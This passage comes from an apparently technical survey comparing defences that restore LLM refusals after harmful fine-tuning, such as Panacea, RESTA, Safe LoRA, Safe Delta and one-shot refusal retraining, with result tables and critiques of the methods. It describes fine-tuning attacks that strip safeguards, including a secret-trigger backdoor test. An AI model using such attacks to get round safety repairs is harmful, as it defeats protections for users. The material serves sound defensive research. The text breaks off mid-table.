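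The length of the perturbation controls the tradeoff between safety and accuracy, much as the mask ratio does in Antidote. These results are for GSM8K:

| Length ρ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score | 45.8 | 43.8 | 34.9 | 20.1 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Accuracy | 16.2 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.7 | 13.5 | 6.0 |

The default of 1 looks well chosen for this task. Doubling it removed most of the remaining harmful answers but left accuracy a sixth lower than the undefended model's.

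Wang and colleagues also found that the perturbation was largest in the early layers of Llama 2, the middle and final layers of Gemma 2, and the later layers of Qwen2. They conclude that these layers matter most for safety. But, as with Targeted Vaccine's layer scores, the same layers might matter just as much for ordinary text.

### Cost, and an outside comparison with Antidote

Panacea calculates three gradients per training step instead of one. In the preprint, this increased fine-tuning time from 0.17 to 0.42 hours, with no extra memory. Wang and colleagues argue that Panacea still saves time compared with Vaccine, because Vaccine added 0.54 hours to safety training. However, Panacea adds 0.25 hours for every customer, so its total added time exceeds Vaccine's from the third customer onwards.

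The preprint compares Panacea only with defences that act before fine-tuning. Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026) compared Panacea with Antidote in *Jailbreak to Protect*, while evaluating their own defence. They fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples from GSM8K and BeaverTails. The provider's harmful examples came from a different dataset, which makes the test harder and more realistic. Each cell gives the average harmful score over three runs, with the reported spread between runs.

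| Harmful share | Undefended | Antidote | Panacea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.0 ± 1.0 | 22.2 ± 3.4 | 19.9 ± 2.4 |
| 10% | 75.2 ± 0.5 | 27.2 ± 1.7 | 36.2 ± 14.4 |
| 30% | 79.1 ± 0.1 | 45.4 ± 19.8 | 47.4 ± 18.1 |
| 50% | 80.7 ± 0.5 | 49.8 ± 20.1 | 52.5 ± 22.3 |

Antidote had a lower average whenever the data contained harmful examples, but the runs varied so much that only the accuracy results clearly separate the methods. When 10% of the data was harmful, accuracy was 75.0% with Antidote, 67.1% with Panacea and 69.0% with no defence. Antidote was probably more accurate than no defence because fine-tuning had made the model worse at arithmetic and pruning undid some of the damage.

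Antidote also had a lower harmful score than Panacea on two other models, at 5.3 against 32.0 on Gemma 2 9B and 13.0 against 25.9 on Qwen3 4B. But Panacea was more accurate on Qwen3 4B, at 80.3% against 76.5%.

Panacea sometimes scored worse than no repair. With 2,000 training examples, its harmful score was 88.3, compared with 79.3 for the undefended model. With 1,500, the scores were 81.9 and 77.0. Perhaps the fixed-length perturbation was too large for the model and the judge marked broken text as harmful, as it may have done with the strongest random noise, but the published scores don't confirm this.

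Ham and colleagues also found that Panacea increased fine-tuning time from 3.9 to 18.2 minutes and memory use from 39 to 75 GB, while Antidote added 2.1 minutes after fine-tuning. Researchers often spend less effort tuning a competitor's method than their own, so the results may understate what Panacea can do, but its good results in the preprint evidently don't carry over automatically to a new model and dataset.

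### Comparing a repair with random damage

If random noise lowers the harmful score, a lower score after repair doesn't show that the method targeted anything specific to harm. Antidote's tests with harmless data raised the same doubt. A fair test would compare each repair with random changes to the model's weights that reduce accuracy by the same amount.

Suppose a repair lowers the harmful score from 60 to 30 and accuracy from 90% to 86%. A researcher then adds random noise to the undefended model, adjusts the noise's strength until accuracy is also 86%, and repeats this with several random draws. If the noisy models have an average harmful score of 35, the repair's targeting accounts for five points of the 30-point drop, and general disruption could account for the other 25.

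A related control is to make a random change of the same size. *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* (2026) used this control in robotics. Replacing selected rows of weights raised the number of successful trials from 659 to 692 out of 763. Moving the same rows equally far in random directions lowered it from 657 to 652 out of 762. This control, which used a single random draw, shows that the direction of the edit mattered. Ponkshe and colleagues used random directions for a similar purpose in their tests of safety subspaces.

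Panacea probably passes the size test. If the noise intensity is a standard deviation σ, noise over n weights has a length of about σ√n. Rank-32 LoRA on just one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in each of 32 layers trains about 8.4 million weights, so even the weakest noise, at 0.001, would have a length of about 2.9. Panacea more than halved the harmful score with a perturbation of length 1.

The accuracy test matters more to a customer, but the evidence on it is patchier. Panacea passed at least on GSM8K with Llama 2, where it lowered the harmful score by 25.7 points without reducing accuracy, while the preprint reports that noise significantly impaired the task. The preprint's main tables don't compare Panacea with noise, so there is no matched figure for SST2 or AGNEWS, where Panacea lowered accuracy somewhat. In Ham and colleagues' SST2 test, Panacea lowered the harmful score from 79.4 to 73.4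 and accuracy from 95.8% to 89.8%. Random noise might well reduce the harmful score as much with the same six-point loss of accuracy.

### Whether Panacea is a post-hoc repair

Wang and colleagues classify Panacea as a post-fine-tuning method because the provider adds the perturbation at the end, but the full procedure changes every step of training. A provider can apply Antidote to a model that a customer has already fine-tuned, but not Panacea, which it must run on every job in case the data turns out to be harmful.

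The preprint's own tests suggest that most of this extra work is unnecessary. Setting λ to zero removes the harmful term from the weight updates, which leaves ordinary fine-tuning followed by a single perturbation. Another test kept the modified training but left out the final perturbation. Both used GSM8K with a 10% harmful share:

| Version | Harmful score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 45.8 | 16.2 |
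| Modified training, no final perturbation | 44.3 | 16.0 |
| Ordinary training, final perturbation (λ = 0) | 22.2 | 17.1 |
| Full Panacea | 20.1 | 16.7 |

The final perturbation alone achieved 92% of the improvement. It amounts to one step that makes harmful answers less likely, in a direction calculated from one batch of harmful examples. Because the training before it was ordinary, a provider could calculate almost the same step after fine-tuning, even months later, using one extra gradient in total instead of two per training step. However, the λ = 0 result comes from a single task and model, and the preprint does not develop this simpler version into a separate method. Raising λ to 0.01 lowered the harmful score to 5.3 but also reduced accuracy to 8.7%.

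## RESTA, Safe LoRA, Safe Delta and IRR: editing the weight change

RESTA, Safe LoRA, Safe Delta and IRR all work on the weight change, the difference between a model's weights after and before the customer's fine-tuning:

δ = θ_ft − θ_aligned.

Here θ_ft and θ_aligned are the weights of the fine-tuned and aligned models, so δ has one number for every weight. With LoRA, δ is the product BA for each adapted matrix. With full-parameter fine-tuning, which updates every weight, the provider subtracts θ_aligned from θ_ft to get δ.

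The weight change δ contains everything useful and harmful that the model learned from the customer's data. Setting δ to zero would restore the refusals but also remove the useful learning, so the four methods try to correct the harmful part and keep the rest. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeTune*, a software library of repair methods, that the more narrowly such a method edits the model, the more it depends on correctly locating safety in the model.

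### Adding, projecting and removing

Suppose a model has only two weights. Increasing the first improves performance on the customer's task, and increasing the second makes the model refuse more harmful requests. Fine-tuning changed the weights by (4, −1), a large gain on the task and a small loss of safety. The provider also has a safety vector, (0, 2), which is an aligned model's weights minus an unaligned model's.

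| Edit | Resulting change |
|---|---|
| None | (4, −1) |
| Add half the safety vector | (4, 0) |
| Project the change onto the line of the safety vector | (0, −1) |
| Remove the entry that reduces safety | (4, 0) |

Adding and removing both give the ideal result, because safety and the task depend on different weights in this example. Projection keeps only the part of the change that lies along the safety vector, so it discards the useful change of 4 and keeps the harmful change of −1.

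Projection methods remove the part of the weight change at right angles to the alignment direction, on the assumption that this part destroys refusals. *AsFT*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, supports this assumption with the observation that such changes quickly made models unsafe. But in a model with billions of weights, most of a customer's useful change is probably also at right angles to any one direction, so projection would remove that too. Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that harm and skill share the same directions is another reason to doubt that projection can separate them.

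### RESTA: adding a safety vector

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, introduced RESTA, short for "restoring safety through task arithmetic". It adds a scaled safety vector to the fine-tuned weights:

θ_repaired = θ_ft + γδ_safe, where δ_safe = θ_aligned − θ_unaligned.

To get θ_unaligned, Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned model on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. They then subtracted θ_unaligned from the aligned model to get a vector for safety. They didn't use the base model from before safety training because alignment usually teaches a model to be helpful as well as harmless, so the vector would contain both. They calculated one vector for LoRA and another for full fine-tuning, and reused each for every task.

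The formula assumes that fine-tuning adds a useful change to the weights and an unwanted step away from safety, −λδ_safe. Adding γδ_safe leaves −(λ − γ)δ_safe, so the repair fully cancels the unwanted step if γ equals λ. The provider doesn't know λ, which presumably differs between customers. Bhardwaj and colleagues used γ = 0.5 throughout.

They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on five ordinary datasets: Alpaca instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, a set of coding problems, and GSM8K. GPT-4 judged the answers to harmful requests. The first two rows below give harmful scores averaged over the five fine-tuned models, and the other rows give task accuracy.

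| Test | Aligned | LoRA, undefended | LoRA, RESTA | Full fine-tuning, undefended | Full fine-tuning, RESTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatQA (harmful) | 2.2 | 33.6 | 13.2 | 22.2 | 4.7 |
| HarmfulQA (harmful) | 1.5 | 18.2 | 5.9 | 10.6 | 1.5 |
| Chinese reasoning | 61.4 | 65.0 | 64.2 | 65.8 | 65.8 |
| Hindi inference | 35.6 | 41.5 | 40.6 | 43.2 | 43.0 |
| English reasoning | 87.0 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
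| Code | 11.6 | 15.9 | 14.6 | 18.3 | 17.7 |
| GSM8K | 22.7 | 26.4 | 26.4 | 31.4 | 31.8 |

The 100 questions used to build RESTA's safety vector came from CatQA, so CatQA is a weaker test than HarmfulQA. With LoRA, RESTA reduced the harmful score by 68% on HarmfulQA and 61% on CatQA, so the overlap doesn't explain the result. After full fine-tuning, the repaired models were about as safe on HarmfulQA as the aligned model.

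The paper reports an average accuracy loss of 2.41% with LoRA. This is a relative figure, equivalent to about 0.8 percentage points. The largest loss, on code, is two problems out of 164.

The vector worked less well in other languages. On a Vietnamese translation of CatQA, it lowered the fully fine-tuned model's harmful score from 45.5 to 24.1, though even the aligned model scored 10.2.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also tried DARE, which sets a random 30% of δ to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. With LoRA, DARE alone lowered the CatQA score only from 33.6 to 31.5, and adding it to RESTA lowered the score from 13.2 to 12.2. These results suggest that removing changes at random does little for safety, at least at this rate, which makes DARE a useful control for methods that remove parts of δ.

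The main limitation of these results is that none of the customers' data was deliberately harmful, so RESTA repaired only the milder damage that ordinary fine-tuning does.

### Safe LoRA: projecting the change

*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) handles each weight matrix separately. It first calculates an alignment matrix, V = W_aligned − W_unaligned, using the public base model as the unaligned one, despite the concern that this mixes helpfulness with safety. When Hsu, Lin and colleagues tried a deliberately misaligned model instead, the repaired models had very similar harmfulness ratings.

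The provider then calculates

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖_F,

where ‖V‖_F is the norm of V, taken over all its entries. Multiplying the customer's change ΔW by C gives the projected change. Safe LoRA replaces ΔW with CΔW only where the two point in sufficiently different directions:

⟨ΔW, CΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖_F ‖CΔW‖_F) < τ.

The left side is the cosine similarity that NLSR also uses, and τ is a threshold. In the two-weight example, the similarity between (4, −1) and its projection is about 0.24, so Safe LoRA would project this change at the threshold of 0.35 that Hsu and colleagues used for one task. It would leave (4, −3) unchanged because its similarity is 0.6, even though that change moves further against safety.

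C is a fast substitute for the standard projection matrix, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, and takes 0.0086 seconds to calculate instead of 2.17. But it is not a true projection, because its effect depends on the size of V. C turns (4, −1) into (0, −2) when V = (0, 2), but into (0, −0.02) when V = (0, 0.02). When V is small, Safe LoRA nearly erases the customer's change, leaving the matrix close to its aligned values.

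The exact formula has the opposite problem, because it simplifies to the identity matrix when V is square and invertible, and the projection then changes nothing. The matrices that Hsu and colleagues adapted in Llama 2 are square. The exact version still restored safety in their test, presumably because V had no usable inverse or because rounding errors affected the calculation.

In the main experiments, they fine-tuned two chat models on 100 purely harmful examples, on 1,000 conversations to summarise plus the same 100 harmful examples, or on Alpaca. They calculated the attack success rate by searching for refusal keywords. The task score is the percentage of word overlap for summaries and the MT-Bench score otherwise, for which GPT-4 rates general answers from 1 to 10.

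| Model and data | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, Safe LoRA | Task score, aligned | Task score, undefended | Task score, Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, harmful only | 95.8 | 3.0 | 6.31 | 4.54 | 6.34 |
| Llama 3 8B, harmful only | 94.9 | 6.4 | 5.18 | 5.85 | 5.05 |
| Llama 2 7B, summaries and harmful | 45.5 | 8.8 | 34.0 | 50.7 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, summaries and harmful | 20.6 | 10.3 | 28.7 | 49.4 | 49.0 |
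| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 86.7 | 6.7 | 6.31 | 5.06 | 5.62 |

For the purely harmful data, Hsu and colleagues projected every adapted matrix, and both models ended up close to where they were before fine-tuning. Llama 3's MT-Bench score rose from 5.18 in the aligned model to 5.85 after fine-tuning, then fell to 5.05 after repair. This would be expected if Safe LoRA had erased the fine-tuning altogether. That is a good outcome when all the data is harmful, but it doesn't show that projection can remove harmful behavior while keeping useful skills.

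The summarisation results are better evidence. In Llama 2, Safe LoRA projected only seven of the 64 adapted matrices, and the model kept nearly all its improvement at summarising. Deleting the change in those seven matrices might have worked equally well, and testing that would show how much the projection itself contributes.

The simpler defence of adding about ten safety examples to the customer's data was also competitive on this task, with an attack success rate of 10.3% and a summary score of 50.2. On Alpaca, where those examples were a tiny part of some 50,000, the attack success rate was still 80%, so Safe LoRA has a clear advantage on large datasets.

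The Alpaca attack success rate of 86.7% probably exaggerates the damage, because GPT-4 rated the same answers only 2.25 out of 5 for harmfulness on average. Many answers evidently contained no refusal keyword but were not very harmful.

Safe LoRA did much worse in Yi and colleagues' comparison with NLSR, where its average harmful score on SST2 was only about eight points below the undefended model's.

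### Safe Delta and IRR: keeping part of the change

Safe Delta and IRR select individual entries of δ to keep. Removing an entry returns the weight to its aligned value, whereas Antidote sets the weights it prunes to zero. This should make removal less risky, since removing every entry would restore the aligned model.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Delta*, treat the choice as a budgeting problem. The method first estimates how much safety the weight change has cost. It then selects the entries that keep as much of the customer's gain as possible while limiting the total loss of safety, and finally adds a compensation vector to offset the loss that remains. The repair therefore has the form

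θ_repaired = θ_aligned + m ⊙ δ + c,

where m has a 1 for each entry to keep and a 0 for each entry to remove, and c is the compensation. If uⱼ is the usefulness of entry j, sⱼ its safety cost and b the budget, the selection amounts to

maximise Σⱼ mⱼuⱼ, subject to Σⱼ mⱼsⱼ ≤ b.

Suppose a fine-tuned model has four changed weights and a safety budget of 3:

| Entry | Usefulness | Safety cost | Keep? |
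|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | No |
| B | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| C | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| D | 1 | 1 | No |

Entry A is the most useful, but it alone would exceed the budget. B and C together use the whole budget and give a usefulness of 7, the highest possible within it. The compensation vector is then meant to offset their combined harm to safety, which is 3. A larger budget keeps more of the customer's training but leaves more harm for the vector to correct.

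Safe Delta accepts some damage to safety from changes that are especially useful for the task, which seems sensible if most weights affect both. It depends on good estimates of usefulness and damage. It also adds up the damage from each change separately, so it ignores interactions, such as two changes that are harmless alone but harmful together. Lu and colleagues report that Safe Delta consistently preserved safety on four varied datasets without reducing the gains from harmless data.

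IRR stands for "identify, remove and recalibrate". *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (2024) describes it as finding the entries of δ that make the model unsafe, removing them, and adjusting the ones that remain. In symbols,

θ_repaired = θ_aligned + (1 − u) ⊙ (δ + r),

where u has a 1 for each entry that IRR judges unsafe, and r is the adjustment to the others. IRR starts by asking which changes are harmful, while Safe Delta weighs harm against usefulness. With the four entries above, a rule that removed only the costliest would delete A and keep B, C and D.

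Both methods rely on fine-tuning making more weight changes than necessary. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite earlier work in which models performed competitively after losing over 90% of their weight changes. This redundancy leaves room to remove harmful changes, but only if the method can identify them.

Unlike removal alone, the final adjustments can move weights to values that neither the aligned model nor the fine-tuned model had. If the compensation vector is too large or points in the wrong direction, the repaired model could do worse than both.

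### The 2026 re-test

*TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, July 2026) tested RESTA, Safe LoRA and Safe Delta, but not IRR, under the same conditions, as competitors to its own method, which learns one safety patch in advance for all customers. The experiments fine-tuned all the weights of two models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3.5 9B, for five epochs. Each repair method had one default strength: γ = 1 for RESTA, a threshold of 0.35 for Safe LoRA, and a setting of 1 for Safe Delta.

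In the first test, the customers' data was entirely harmful. The table gives safety rates on StrongREJECT, a separate set of harmful requests, so higher is better.

| Model and harmful data | Undefended | RESTA | Safe LoRA | Safe Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 100 ShadowAlignment examples | 18 | 99 | 18 | 18 |
| Llama, 500 PureBad examples | 10 | 15 | 8 | 12 |
| Llama, 1,000 SafeRLHF examples | 11 | 8 | 23 | 15 |
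| Qwen, 100 ShadowAlignment examples | 3 | 10 | 4 | 44 |
| Qwen, 500 PureBad examples | 5 | 3 | 53 | 15 |
| Qwen, 1,000 SafeRLHF examples | 2 | 3 | 38 | 21 |

RESTA almost completely repaired Llama after fine-tuning on 100 examples but did very little after 500. Without a defense, the safety rates were similarly low, at 18% and 10%, so a provider could not have predicted the difference from those rates alone. The safety rate doesn't measure how far the weights have moved, which may determine how strong the repair has to be.

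Li and colleagues then mixed the PureBad examples with an ordinary task. Each cell below gives the safety rate, with task accuracy in brackets.

| Model and task | Undefended | RESTA | Safe LoRA | Safe Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SAMSum | 11 (47) | 13 (48) | 83 (8) | 98 (37) |
| Llama, SQL | 20 (76) | 21 (76) | 93 (49) | 98 (69) |
| Llama, GSM8K | 12 (40) | 21 (43) | 92 (33) | 98 (2) |
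| Qwen, SAMSum | 2 (50) | 30 (49) | 86 (50) | 100 (44) |
| Qwen, SQL | 4 (77) | 4 (78) | 68 (90) | 100 (61) |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 1 (59) | 50 (63) | 99 (67) | 100 (78) |

Safe Delta reached a safety rate of at least 98% every time, but it reduced Llama's accuracy on GSM8K from 40% to 2%. Safe LoRA cut Llama's SAMSum score from 47% to 8%. RESTA barely affected accuracy, but most of its repaired models were still unsafe.

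Safe LoRA and Safe Delta mostly did better on mixed data than on purely harmful data. Li and colleagues suggest that training on a task as well as on harmful examples changes the weights more, which leads Safe Delta to suppress more of the change. Consistent with this, Safe Delta's safety rate rose from 44% to 83% when they trained Qwen on the ShadowAlignment examples for 30 epochs instead of five. A repair can apparently work less well on a lightly corrupted model than on a heavily corrupted one.

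Besides suppressing the customer's change, these repairs probably damaged the models' existing abilities, or at least their ability to give answers in the expected form. If the repair had only returned the models to their aligned state, the summary score should have been near that of an ordinary chat model. In Hsu and colleagues' experiments, the closely related Llama 3 8B scored 28.7% on summaries before any fine-tuning, far above the repaired model's 8%. Llama's 2% on GSM8K is also too low for a model that has only lost its extra training.

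The same methods sometimes improved accuracy. Safe Delta raised Qwen's GSM8K score from 59% to 78% on mixed data, and Llama's from 55% to 71% when the customer's data was harmless. Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had weakened the models' original mathematical skills and that the repair partly restored them. But on harmless GSM8K data, Safe Delta cut Qwen's accuracy from 42% to 20%. Because accuracy on a single task can rise or fall this much, a provider could not safely release a repaired model without testing it.

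### Differences from the original experiments

RESTA does worse in the re-test mainly because of the fine-tuning data. The original tests used ordinary datasets, while the re-test trained models on up to 1,000 harmful examples. Full-parameter fine-tuning is a less likely explanation, since Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested it and found that RESTA worked better with it than with LoRA.

Safe LoRA's effect may depend heavily on the type of fine-tuning. In the original summary experiment, LoRA adapted two attention matrices per layer, and Safe LoRA projected seven of these matrices in total. Full-parameter fine-tuning changes every matrix in the model, so the same threshold of 0.35 could lead to far more projections. Hsu and colleagues tested full fine-tuning only once, on 100 purely harmful examples. Safe LoRA lowered the attack success rate from 95.5% to 3.0%, but the test included no customer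 task, so it couldn't show whether the projections hurt task performance.

They also changed the rule for purely harmful examples, projecting every matrix. They reasoned that the projected and original weights were so far apart that the model must have trained in an unsafe direction. Li and colleagues list only the fixed threshold, which may explain why Safe LoRA left Llama's safety rate at 8% on PureBad.

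The re-test also used different reference models. It built its safety vectors by training the aligned models on 5,000 harmful BeaverTails examples, whereas Bhardwaj and colleagues used 100 questions and Hsu and colleagues used the public base model. A vector from 5,000 examples may be longer and point in a somewhat different direction, so γ = 1 in the re-test isn't necessarily twice as strong a repair as γ = 0.5 in the original.

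Li and colleagues had an interest in their own method doing well, but they apparently made a serious effort with the others. They chose each default to balance safety and accuracy well, and tested each method at a range of strengths.

### Why one repair strength does not suit every customer

Li and colleagues tested how a single RESTA setting would serve different customers. They used one Llama model fine-tuned on PureBad to represent a malicious customer and another fine-tuned on SAMSum to represent a harmless one. Raising RESTA's strength increased the PureBad model's safety rate from 10.5% to 74.4%, which still left about a quarter of its answers unsafe. The same increase cut the SAMSum model's accuracy from 50.4% to 6.3%.

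The two-weight example can show why this happens. Suppose the safety vector is (−1, 2), which increases safety but also slightly reverses the customer's task. Fine-tuning moved the malicious customer's model by (0, −6) and the harmless customer's by (4, −0.5).

| Strength γ | Malicious customer | Harmless customer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, −6) | (4, −0.5) |
| 0.25 | (−0.25, −5.5) | (3.75, 0) |
| 3 | (−3, 0) | (1, 5.5) |

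No single strength γ works for both customers. A strength of 0.25 suits the harmless customer but hardly helps with the malicious one. At 3, the malicious customer's model is safe again, but the harmless customer loses three-quarters of the gain on the task and gets a model that probably over-refuses. If the safety vector had no effect on the task, the provider could use a high strength for everyone with less harm to accuracy, though over-refusal would still be a concern.

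Safe LoRA and Safe Delta partly adapt to each model by selecting which matrices or entries to edit. But the provider still has to set a threshold or a budget, and both methods showed a similar tradeoff in the re-test.

A provider could, however, tune the strength γ for each task, as Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest. In the re-test, RESTA took only 6.7 seconds per customer, compared with 27 for Safe Delta and 123 for Safe LoRA. Applying it at several strengths would take little time, but the provider would also have to generate and score answers at each one. It could hold back some of the customer's data to measure accuracy and use its own harmful requests to measure safety.

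Tuning the strength separately for each customer would easily solve the problem for the two in Li and colleagues' test. The malicious customer has no legitimate task to protect, so the provider could use a very high strength for that model and a low one for the SAMSum model. Models trained on mixed data are harder to repair, because they need a strong repair that also leaves the task intact. RESTA's default setting lowered accuracy by at most one point on mixed data, so the repair could be stronger, but the strength test covered only purely harmful and purely harmless data.

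The choice of safety vector may matter more than its strength. When Li and colleagues kept RESTA's simple addition but replaced its vector with their own patch, the safety rate for the same pair of customers was 97.8% and the accuracy was 46.3%.

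## One-shot repair: retraining on a single refusal

The most obvious way to restore refusals is to train the fine-tuned model on refusals again. This needs only harmful requests paired with safe answers, not a safety vector or mask, but it is usually expensive and lowers task performance. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) report that retraining on a single well-chosen example avoids both problems. The paper was released in January and later appeared at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference.

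In the chosen example, a user asks "How can I bypass system security checks?" and the model answers "Sorry, I can't help you. Please follow security guidelines." The provider trains the fine-tuned model on this pair for ten epochs at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. With only one example, each epoch is one training step, so the repair takes ten steps. On Llama 2 7B, this took 0.02 GPU-hours, or a little over a minute.

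### Choosing the example

Zhang and colleagues started with 256 harmful requests from 11 categories and had Llama 2 7B Chat write the refusals. They chose among these pairs with a two-level optimisation, in which one problem contains another. The inner problem is ordinary training: starting from the fine-tuned model θ*, train on the chosen examples to get a repaired model θ(w). Here w is a list with a 1 for each chosen example and a 0 for every other. The outer problem looks for the choice that gives the best repaired model:

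min over w of D_harm(θ₀, θ(w)) + D_task(θ*, θ(w)) + λ‖w‖².

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two models differ in the probabilities they give to possible answers. The first term pulls the repaired model's responses to harmful requests towards those of the aligned model θ₀, and the second pulls its responses to the customer's task towards those of the fine-tuned model. The last term favours small selections, but it is the same for every candidate if the number of examples is fixed at one.

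Suppose refusal A leaves a divergence of 0.2 on harmful requests and 0.5 on the task, while refusal B leaves 0.3 and 0.1. The method picks B because its total is lower (0.4 against 0.7), even though A restores refusals slightly better.

This procedure may be unnecessary, because a provider could probably write a suitable example by hand. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples, which raised its attack success rate to 95.2%, then tried retraining it on each of 14 different refusals. The 11 about a specific topic, such as malware or fraud, left rates between 0.6% and 16.4%, averaging 7.4%. The three general ones, including a refusal to answer "How can I cause damage?", left at most 0.3%. A question-and-answer pair from an Anthropic dataset also worked, although the model's answer in it is only that it doesn't understand the request.

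Using one fixed example also means the provider does not have to separate the customer's harmful data from the task data, as the outer problem requires. A provider that could separate them could delete the harmful data instead.

### Results in the original experiments

The main tests used 100 harmful examples, alone or mixed with data for a customer's task. A classifier from the HarmBench test suite judged the answers to 330 harmful requests.

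| Model and data | Attack success, aligned | Undefended | Repaired | Task score, undefended | Task score, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmful only | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 | – | – |
| Mistral 7B, harmful only | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B, harmful only | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K and harmful | 1.5 | 93.6 | 0.0 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K and harmful | 23.6 | 97.0 | 17.3 | 51.2 | 51.1 |
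| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K and harmful | 12.1 | 96.4 | 10.0 | 80.3 | 80.2 |

All three models ended up slightly safer than before fine-tuning. Results on SQL and SAMSum were similar, and the repair never lowered a task score on mixed data by more than 0.2 points. The repair worked equally well after fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples, leaving rates of 0.0% for Llama, 17.0% for Mistral and 10.6% for Qwen.

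Zhang and colleagues also tried to defeat the repair. In one test, the customer's file contained the same question used for the repair, paired with a harmful answer. In another, the model learned to misbehave mainly when a request contained a secret trigger. The repaired Llama had an attack success rate of 0.0% in both cases, and the other two models' rates stayed below their levels before fine-tuning.

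More examples did not help. As the researchers added refusals, safety improved little and task performance dropped noticeably.

One sample answer suggests that the model learns the new refusal instead of recovering its old one. When asked how to make a pipe bomb, the aligned Llama refused and explained that such devices are illegal and dangerous. The repaired model refused in one sentence and added "Please follow safety guidelines", which nearly repeats the training example.

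The researchers also repaired GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which requires at least ten examples, so they used ten. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the repair lowered the attack success rate from 96.4% to 0.0%. In a separate test on harmless SQL data, it lowered the rate from 12.4% to 0.0% and the SQL score from 100.0 to 99.8. These results show that retraining can work without access to the weights, which methods such as Antidote and RESTA require, but they don't confirm that one example is enough for GPT-4.1.

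### The low-rank argument

To explain these results, Zhang and colleagues examined the safety gradient, the change to the weights that would most quickly make the refusal more likely. For each weight matrix, they used a singular value decomposition to split the gradient into separate directions, each with a singular value σ that gives its size. They then calculated how much of the gradient the largest k directions account for:

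CER(k) = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (sum of all σ²).

If a gradient had singular values of 6, 3 and 2, the squares would be 36, 9 and 4, and the first two directions would account for 45/49 of the total, or 92%. In the real models, where these matrices have thousands of directions, the top 20 accounted for 86% of the gradient in Llama 2, 92% in Llama 3.1, 94% in Mistral and 95% in Qwen2.5.

They compared the gradient from one general refusal with the average gradient over the whole safety set. Their overlap measure is 0 if the two gradients' output directions are at right angles and 1 if one set of directions contains the other. For the main example, it was 0.85 in Llama 2, 0.88 in Llama 3.1, 0.91 in Mistral and 0.94 in Qwen2.5. If different refusals all push the model in nearly the same few directions, training on one could have much the same effect as training on hundreds.

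The first part of this argument is weaker than it looks, because any short example gives a low-rank gradient. Each token contributes a single direction to a weight matrix's gradient, so a 40-token example gives at most 40 directions, whatever its topic. In Llama 2, the top 100 directions hold only 95% of the gradient, so the researchers may have measured a longer text or a batch. The paper says safety gradients are the most concentrated, but the table includes no other kind of gradient for comparison.

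The overlap figures also need a comparison. An average over 256 examples can spread across many directions, in which case it would overlap substantially with almost any gradient. The same measurement for a recipe or a harmful answer would show whether 0.85 is high. According to the introduction, the main safety directions are nearly opposite to the harmful gradients. A measurement of this would be good evidence, but the paper doesn't report one.

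Zhang and colleagues tested this more directly by editing the weights using only the top directions of the safety gradient. They found that 20 directions were enough to restore safety to its level before fine-tuning, although they give the number as 50 in their appendix. The edit's strength also mattered a lot. Below 0.8 many attacks still succeeded, and above 1.2 the model refused so many harmless requests that task performance fell rapidly. That is a narrow range for a provider to hit without testing each model.

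### What the convergence theorem proves

Zhang and colleagues repaired Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, and all three converged within ten epochs. They offer a theorem to explain why size made no difference. It covers plain gradient descent on a loss L and makes three assumptions:

- Near each step, some matrix H bounds the curvature of the loss. Its largest eigenvalue is at most ℓ, and its effective rank (the sum of its eigenvalues divided by the largest) is at most r.
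- The loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, ½‖∇L‖² ≥ μ(L − L*), where L* is the lowest possible loss. This means that training cannot get stuck at a point where the loss is higher than L*.
- The step size η is at most 1/(ℓr).

Under these assumptions, each step multiplies the remaining excess loss, L − L*, by at most 1 − μη. Getting within ε of the lowest loss then takes on the order of

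r × (ℓ/μ) × log((L₀ − L*)/ε)

steps, where L₀ is the starting loss. The number of weights doesn't appear in this formula.

However, the low-rank assumption is unnecessary here. The proof limits the curvature along the gradient by the sum of the eigenvalues, which is at most ℓr. The largest eigenvalue, ℓ, is also a valid limit, and using it gives the textbook result of about (ℓ/μ) × log((L₀ − L*)/ε) steps. That result doesn't depend explicitly on the number of weights either, and with r = 20 it guarantees convergence in a twentieth of the steps. The theorem therefore doesn't show that low rank makes the repair fast. It also doesn't rule out an effect of model size, since ℓ and μ could change with size.

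More importantly, L is the loss on only the one refusal used for training. A model could learn that refusal perfectly and still explain how to build a bomb. The theorem doesn't cover whether the refusal generalises to other harmful requests, so that has to be tested experimentally.

### The July 2026 re-test

Li and colleagues re-tested one-shot repair alongside RESTA, Safe LoRA and Safe Delta, and it generalised much less well. The table gives safety rates on StrongREJECT. The last three rows are for the 500 PureBad examples mixed with a task.

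| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.1 8B, undefended | One-shot | Qwen3.5 9B, undefended | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
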